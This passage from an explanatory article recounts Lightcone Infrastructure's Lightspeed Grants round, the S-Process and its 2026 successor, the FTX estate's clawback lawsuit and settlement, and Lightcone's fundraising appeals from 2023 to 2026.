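Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice its announced budget. The table SFF published for its own round in the second half of 2023 also lists the amounts for 95 Lightspeed recipients. A first tranche of $5.67 million went to 68 of them. The second tranche, of $3.95 million, included 27 recipients who had received nothing in the first. This fits Habryka's recollection that Lightcone reversed some of its rejections because more money came in. About $450,000 of the total was for recipients who gained nothing from it, because they had already received larger speculation grants.

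Orthogonal, an alignment research group, got the largest recommendation, at $493,000, followed by FAR with about $473,000. Half the recipients got less than $55,000, and two got $1,000 each. The list includes $404,200 for litigation on AI safety, $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI and $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition. This variety comes partly from the method, which SFF says favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that all the evaluators quite like. In the example above, four of the five projects got money on a single evaluator's judgment.

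Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose integrity Pace had doubted, were to get a total of $405,000. The evaluators and funders chose these grants, and if Lightcone could overrule their choices, the system would be much less attractive to donors. So Lightcone's grantmaking software, like its offices and campus, can help people its leaders distrust.

The public record of the round shows how much each recipient was to get, but not what most of the projects were for or whether they worked. For more than two-thirds of the recipients, SFF's table leaves the purpose of the grant to a Lightspeed announcement. Habryka later said that Lightcone should have published its own table, but that this had seemed less urgent once SFF had included the grants in its own. He also said that a retrospective might follow soon, but none seems to have appeared.

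Lightcone Infrastructure reported in 2024 that SFF, Lightspeed and the Future of Life Institute had used the S-Process to distribute more than $100 million over five years. Habryka's best guess was that the process had roughly doubled the good done per dollar, and he was more confident of a gain of at least 20 to 30 per cent. These estimates are weak evidence because he was judging his own invention without a comparison group.

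### Why there was no second round

Lightcone never ran Lightspeed Grants again. Five evaluators had each received $20,000, and the round had taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's. He thought repeating it would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year for running costs. Lightcone did not feel comfortable applying to its own round, and some readers found it odd that an organisation giving away $5 million was asking for donations that same month.

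Open Philanthropy declined to pay for the work. Habryka said it refused to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong and had never asked how much Lightspeed would cost. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for its grants. Habryka thought it reasonable to believe that Tallinn was better placed to pay for Lightspeed, but he had built Lightspeed to bring in other donors. The round did little to achieve that, since SFF's table attributes every Lightspeed grant to Tallinn. Moskovitz later wrote that he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

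### The S-Process after Lightspeed

SFF still uses the S-Process, and its evaluators have struggled with the number of applications. In 2026 they had more than 200 to consider, and Mowshowitz wrote that the process "was clearly breaking down". Each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, which is about nine minutes per application without any meetings. Habryka complained to Chen that SFF wanted every evaluator to read every application, that its form was confusing, and that it had blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups that were relying on them.

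In July 2026 he launched a successor to Lightspeed, described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). It runs every three months, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about. This saves them a lot of time, but it also gives anyone who wants to game the system an acceptable reason to leave a popular project off their list.

Evaluators who want to fund the same project now split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one evaluator has $150,000, another has $50,000, and both want a project to get $60,000. With equal shares, each would pay $30,000, which is 60 per cent of the smaller budget. Under the new rule, they pay $45,000 and $15,000, or 30 per cent of each budget.

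Lightcone Commons also charges funders 3 per cent for Lightcone and 2 per cent for the evaluators they follow, with discounts for the largest donors. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the biggest funders. If it distributed $20 million, Lightcone would receive up to $600,000, more than he had said Lightspeed would need for a year. The funders had settled the first round's grants by November 2026, according to the Lightcone Commons website.

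## The 2023 appeal for funding and the FTX money

On 14 June 2023, a week after Lightcone opened Lightspeed Grants, Habryka asked readers of *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* for money to keep Lightcone itself running. He wanted to raise $3 million to $6 million for the next 12 months. He could not use the Lightspeed money because it belonged to Jaan Tallinn and the other funders, and Lightcone only advised them on where to send it.

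### What the money was for

A reader asked to see the accounts, and Habryka replied that Lightcone had spent about $10.5 million in the past year. Of this, $6.25 million had gone to the campus, though he thought that spending had raised the property's value by about $3.2 million. The Berkeley offices and the Lighthouses had cost $2.25 million and LessWrong $1.2 million. The other $800,000 had gone to smaller projects, legal costs and overheads, including the fee charged by Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that runs workshops on reasoning.

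Habryka warned that these figures were a poor guide to the future. They charged the whole renovation to a single year, and they came from a period when FTX was paying for much of what Lightcone did. He had since made large cuts, and he expected the next year to look like this:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Salaries for nine core staff | 1.6 |
| Software and web hosting | 0.1 |
| Interest on the campus loan | 1.0 |
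| Campus upkeep and supplies | 0.6 |
| Last of the renovation | 0.7 |
| Income from renting out the campus | −1.0 |
| Total to raise | 3.0 |

That total matches the bottom of the range he asked for. The top was much higher mainly because FTX's creditors might want their money back. A bankrupt firm can often claw back money it paid out before it failed, and Habryka estimated that Lightcone might have to return anywhere from nothing to $4 million. He thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million, though he was unsure of the figure. He also wanted about $500,000 for projects such as printing books of LessWrong essays, running an alignment conference and paying whistleblowers. Lightcone would need $5 million to cover those projects and return $1.5 million. If it had to return $4 million instead, it would need $7.5 million, which is more than the top of his range.

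One reader worried that talking about this in public might encourage someone to sue. Habryka had thought about that for a few hours, discussed it with CFAR and others, and decided to be open anyway. He added that he was willing to withhold the money if somebody tried to extort it. Another reader was grateful for the warning, since people deciding whether to donate would want to know that creditors might take some of Lightcone's money.

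Asked what difference a donation would make, Habryka said that it would mostly affect Lightcone's chance of surviving that year. If the appeal fell well short, he would first rent out more of the campus. In the worst case, Lightcone would default on its loan and sell the property, which he expected to be slow and very painful. This answer left donors with little to compare. They couldn't pay for LessWrong alone, for example, because a default might end the organisation that ran the forum.

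### Who paid

Habryka suggested that $1,000 was a reasonable gift from someone who had used LessWrong heavily for years, and the reader who had asked for the accounts promised a cheque for that amount. But he also said Lightcone could not survive without much larger gifts from somebody.

According to Lightcone Infrastructure, two people who had made their money in cryptocurrency each gave $1 million in 2023: Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of Ripple and Stellar. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000.

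Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was the "exit grant" for everything else. The larger part comes to about $1.3 million a year, close to what LessWrong had cost the year before, so Lightcone had to find nearly all the money for the campus elsewhere. SFF also made a grant in 2023, but Habryka recalled that it barely covered the bills Lightcone already had.

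Donations from the four named individuals and half of Open Philanthropy's grant add up to about $3.6 million, not counting any money from SFF. This is more than the minimum Habryka had asked for, although some of it may have arrived before he asked. Lightcone survived as a much smaller organisation. By Habryka's account, its annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million.

### The claim on FTX's grants

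FTX had given Lightcone about $4 million in grants, all of it in 2022. The last was $1.5 million for general support, which the FTX Foundation paid on 3 October, less than six weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Habryka thought Lightcone morally owed the same amount, though he did not say he had based his figure on this grant. According to Habryka, Lightcone had spent almost all the grant money by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on the offices, LessWrong and its sister site for technical research, the AI Alignment Forum.

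FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit on the Rose Garden Inn to the title company handling the sale, in two installments in July and August 2022. The deposit was due to be returned at about the time FTX went bankrupt, and the title company could not reach the FTX firm that had sent it. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned this money and had tried to put the title company and FTX in touch. As far as he knew in June 2024, the title company still had the deposit.

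By then the FTX estate, the bankrupt companies whose new managers were collecting money for creditors, had been pursuing Lightcone for more than a year. It wrote several times in 2023, and Habryka left at least some of the letters unanswered. It also issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena* (Lever, 2023) reported that CFAR asked the bankruptcy court that November to throw the subpoena out. CFAR argued that the donations it received had come from FTX's charitable arm, which was not itself bankrupt.

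The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It named CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation as defendants, and sought almost $5 million for the grants and the deposit combined. One of the Lightcone companies was a charity that Habryka had set up for future projects, and he said it had so far done nothing except hold $50 in a bank account.

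The lawsuit relied partly on the law of fraudulent transfers. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can recover money that a firm gave away in the two years before it failed if the firm meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was already insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong. All of the grants to Lightcone arrived within about eight months of the bankruptcy, well inside the two-year limit.

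The Guardian reported on the case in June 2024 under a headline that began "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". The headline was referring to ties with some of the speakers at events on Lightcone's campus. The reporters repeated the estate's allegation that FTX insiders had funnelled almost $5 million to Lightcone, including the deposit on the hotel. Habryka denied that Lightcone had $5 million of FTX's money. A reader who checked the article against the court complaint found that they broadly agreed on the finances. Another reader replied that the reporters had not warned the public that such complaints are one-sided, and that even after corrections, Habryka's denial did not appear until the tenth paragraph.

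Nobody disputes that FTX funded Lightcone. The estate's allegation that a material portion of the grants went into buying and renovating the hotel was much weaker. Its lawyers made it "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to support later with evidence from the other side's records. Tallinn's loan covered the whole purchase price, and even the estate described the deposit as a loan that Lightcone was to repay once its financing was in place. It is harder to rule out that some FTX money went into the renovation, because the October grant was for general support and Lightcone was about to spend millions on builders.

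In July 2024 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). By the end of November they had settled. Lightcone Infrastructure told donors that it had given the estate $1.7 million, or "around half" of what it had received, though the share is nearer 43 per cent of the $4 million in grants. Legal fees took another 15 per cent, which would be about $600,000, and Habryka said that the case had taken most of his energy for a year. The settlement terms and costs given here come from his account.

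Lightcone did not have the $1.7 million, so Tallinn and SFC, the parent organisation of SFF, supplied it as an advance on future donations. Tallinn pays half of each grant that SFF recommends to Lightcone and withholds the other half as repayment, until he has withheld $1.29 million. He thought this was fairer than recovering the full sum, given how the negotiations had gone. SFF therefore has to recommend about $2.6 million in grants before Lightcone receives them in full again.

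### Should Lightcone have repaid sooner?

After the Guardian's article appeared, a commenter on the EA Forum asked Habryka why he had not returned the money voluntarily. The commenter found it strange that Habryka would keep money FTX might have obtained by fraud, since he had written repeatedly about the harm effective altruists might have done through FTX. The commenter pointed out that Effective Ventures had repaid everything it received from FTX in 2022, and asked why Lightcone had ignored the estate's letters.

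Habryka replied that by the time the fraud became clear, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts. Lightcone ran out of money after paying for the renovation in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF's grant left almost nothing over. He said he probably would have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to. Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, but he said the estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

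Spending the money did not in itself release Lightcone from owing it, as the commenter pointed out and Habryka accepted. Habryka's better argument is that Lightcone couldn't pay, and the details of the Effective Ventures settlement support him. The charity's British and American branches together paid $26,786,503, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. All of it was either money that had come from FTX or money whose original donor had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed at the time that Open Philanthropy was covering the American branch's share of $22.5 million. If he was right, Open Philanthropy made full repayment possible for that branch but had declined to help Lightcone repay in full.

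In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that Effective Ventures' American branch had received in 2018 and 2019. One commenter thought the branch had most likely concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 payments and had agreed to return them so that the estate would drop its claim to the older ones. The branch may therefore have repaid the money as much for legal reasons as out of conscience.

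Lightcone was short of money partly because of its own priorities, however. Individual donors gave it more than $2 million in 2023, and it used its income to keep LessWrong and the campus running. It could have put FTX's creditors first, at the risk of closing. Another commenter calculated that the $700,000 offer was about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and doubted that Lightcone's own means mattered much if the offer was also meant to release CFAR and the company that held the hotel. Habryka thought that if he answered, he might lose legal privilege, the right to keep discussions with his lawyers confidential. Lightcone eventually paid $1 million more than it had offered, which was slightly more than he had thought it morally owed.

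Lightcone could still have replied that it had no money, but Habryka said that everyone had told him to hire a lawyer first. He spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers and asked each of them what to do about the letters. As he remembered it, they all told him to wait, because the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use anything he said against him. He came to think that following this advice was "kind of a mistake" and that a lawyer's advice is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, but he did not feel very guilty about how he had made the decision.

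He also thought that bankruptcy law treats charities unfairly, and noted that judges who had ruled against charities had called for changes. A 1998 US law protects many ordinary donations by individuals who later go bankrupt, and Habryka wanted it to cover companies and foundations too. The commenter who had questioned his offer replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the law doesn't protect gifts from donors who intended to defraud their creditors. The commenter also thought it would be unwise to shorten the period in which an estate can reclaim gifts, since a company's owners could then give its money to charity as soon as they saw it was going to fail. The commenter's main point was about fairness, since Lightcone had at least got some charitable work out of FTX's money, while the victims had got nothing from it. That is a good reason for Lightcone to have paid something,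 though it doesn't determine how much.

### Raising money from readers

By the time Lightcone settled, it had also lost its largest remaining funder. Good Ventures would no longer fund any grants to Lightcone that Open Philanthropy recommended. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Dustin Moskovitz's reputation, and that it could not use Good Ventures' money for almost any project that involved building the rationality community. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone confirmed that Good Ventures had decided first, and that Open Philanthropy never had to decide whether to continue funding Lightcone.

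SFF remained, but it could not easily make up the difference. About half of its evaluators usually had to stand aside from decisions about Lightcone because of friendships or other ties, and Tallinn was now holding back half of whatever the rest recommended. Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone was left with a sixth of its old funding, because two of its three big funders from 2022 had gone and the third would pay half.

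In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. Two-thirds of this was for interest on the campus loan, including the postponed payment for 2024. Lightcone had little room to cut costs. Habryka calculated that laying off a third of the core staff and all the specialist programmers would reduce spending by only about 20 per cent. Donors could have a bench with a plaque for $1,000, and so many wanted one that Lightcone doubled the price. An early donor who gave $150,000 received naming rights to a garden.

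This time Lightcone also gave donors estimates of its cost-effectiveness, which a reader had asked for in 2023. For one estimate, Habryka used an Open Philanthropy survey in which people doing promising work said what had helped them most. He divided the number of times they named each organisation by its spending, and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and LessWrong, against 6.4 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He called this an abuse of numbers, and it has serious flaws. Open Philanthropy had chosen people whose careers had gone in a direction it liked, so the survey could hardly pick up any harm that LessWrong had done. The survey also measured past work rather than the effect of extra money. The same grantmaker thought that LessWrong had been strongly positive, but that its returns on extra money would diminish perhaps three to ten times more steeply than those of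 many other organisations.

Readers disagreed about which part of Lightcone deserved the money. One saw LessWrong as a clear success but worried that new features might make it worse, and would rather have paid to expand the campus. Another wanted to support only the campus and asked Lightcone to split up. Habryka told the first reader that the forum would probably die, as its predecessor had, within three or four years if development slowed sharply. He added that Lightcone's finances gave donors no real way to fund one project without the others.

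The appeal worked. Over the following year, Lightcone received about $3.1 million in donations, almost exactly the gap between its spending and its earnings. Extra grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund helped it make the postponed interest payment without borrowing.

Lightcone was short of money again by December 2025, with less than a month's spending in the bank. Habryka asked for $2 million to carry on as before and said that with less than $1.4 million he expected to close Lightcone and start selling the campus. SFF offered to add 12.5 per cent to donations, half the rate Lightcone had applied for, because Tallinn was still recovering his advance. One critic advised against giving, arguing that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spent and objecting that the campus had hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

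By June 2026, donors had given $1,457,155 through the page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. That was short of the $2 million goal but just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. Some donors may have given in other ways.
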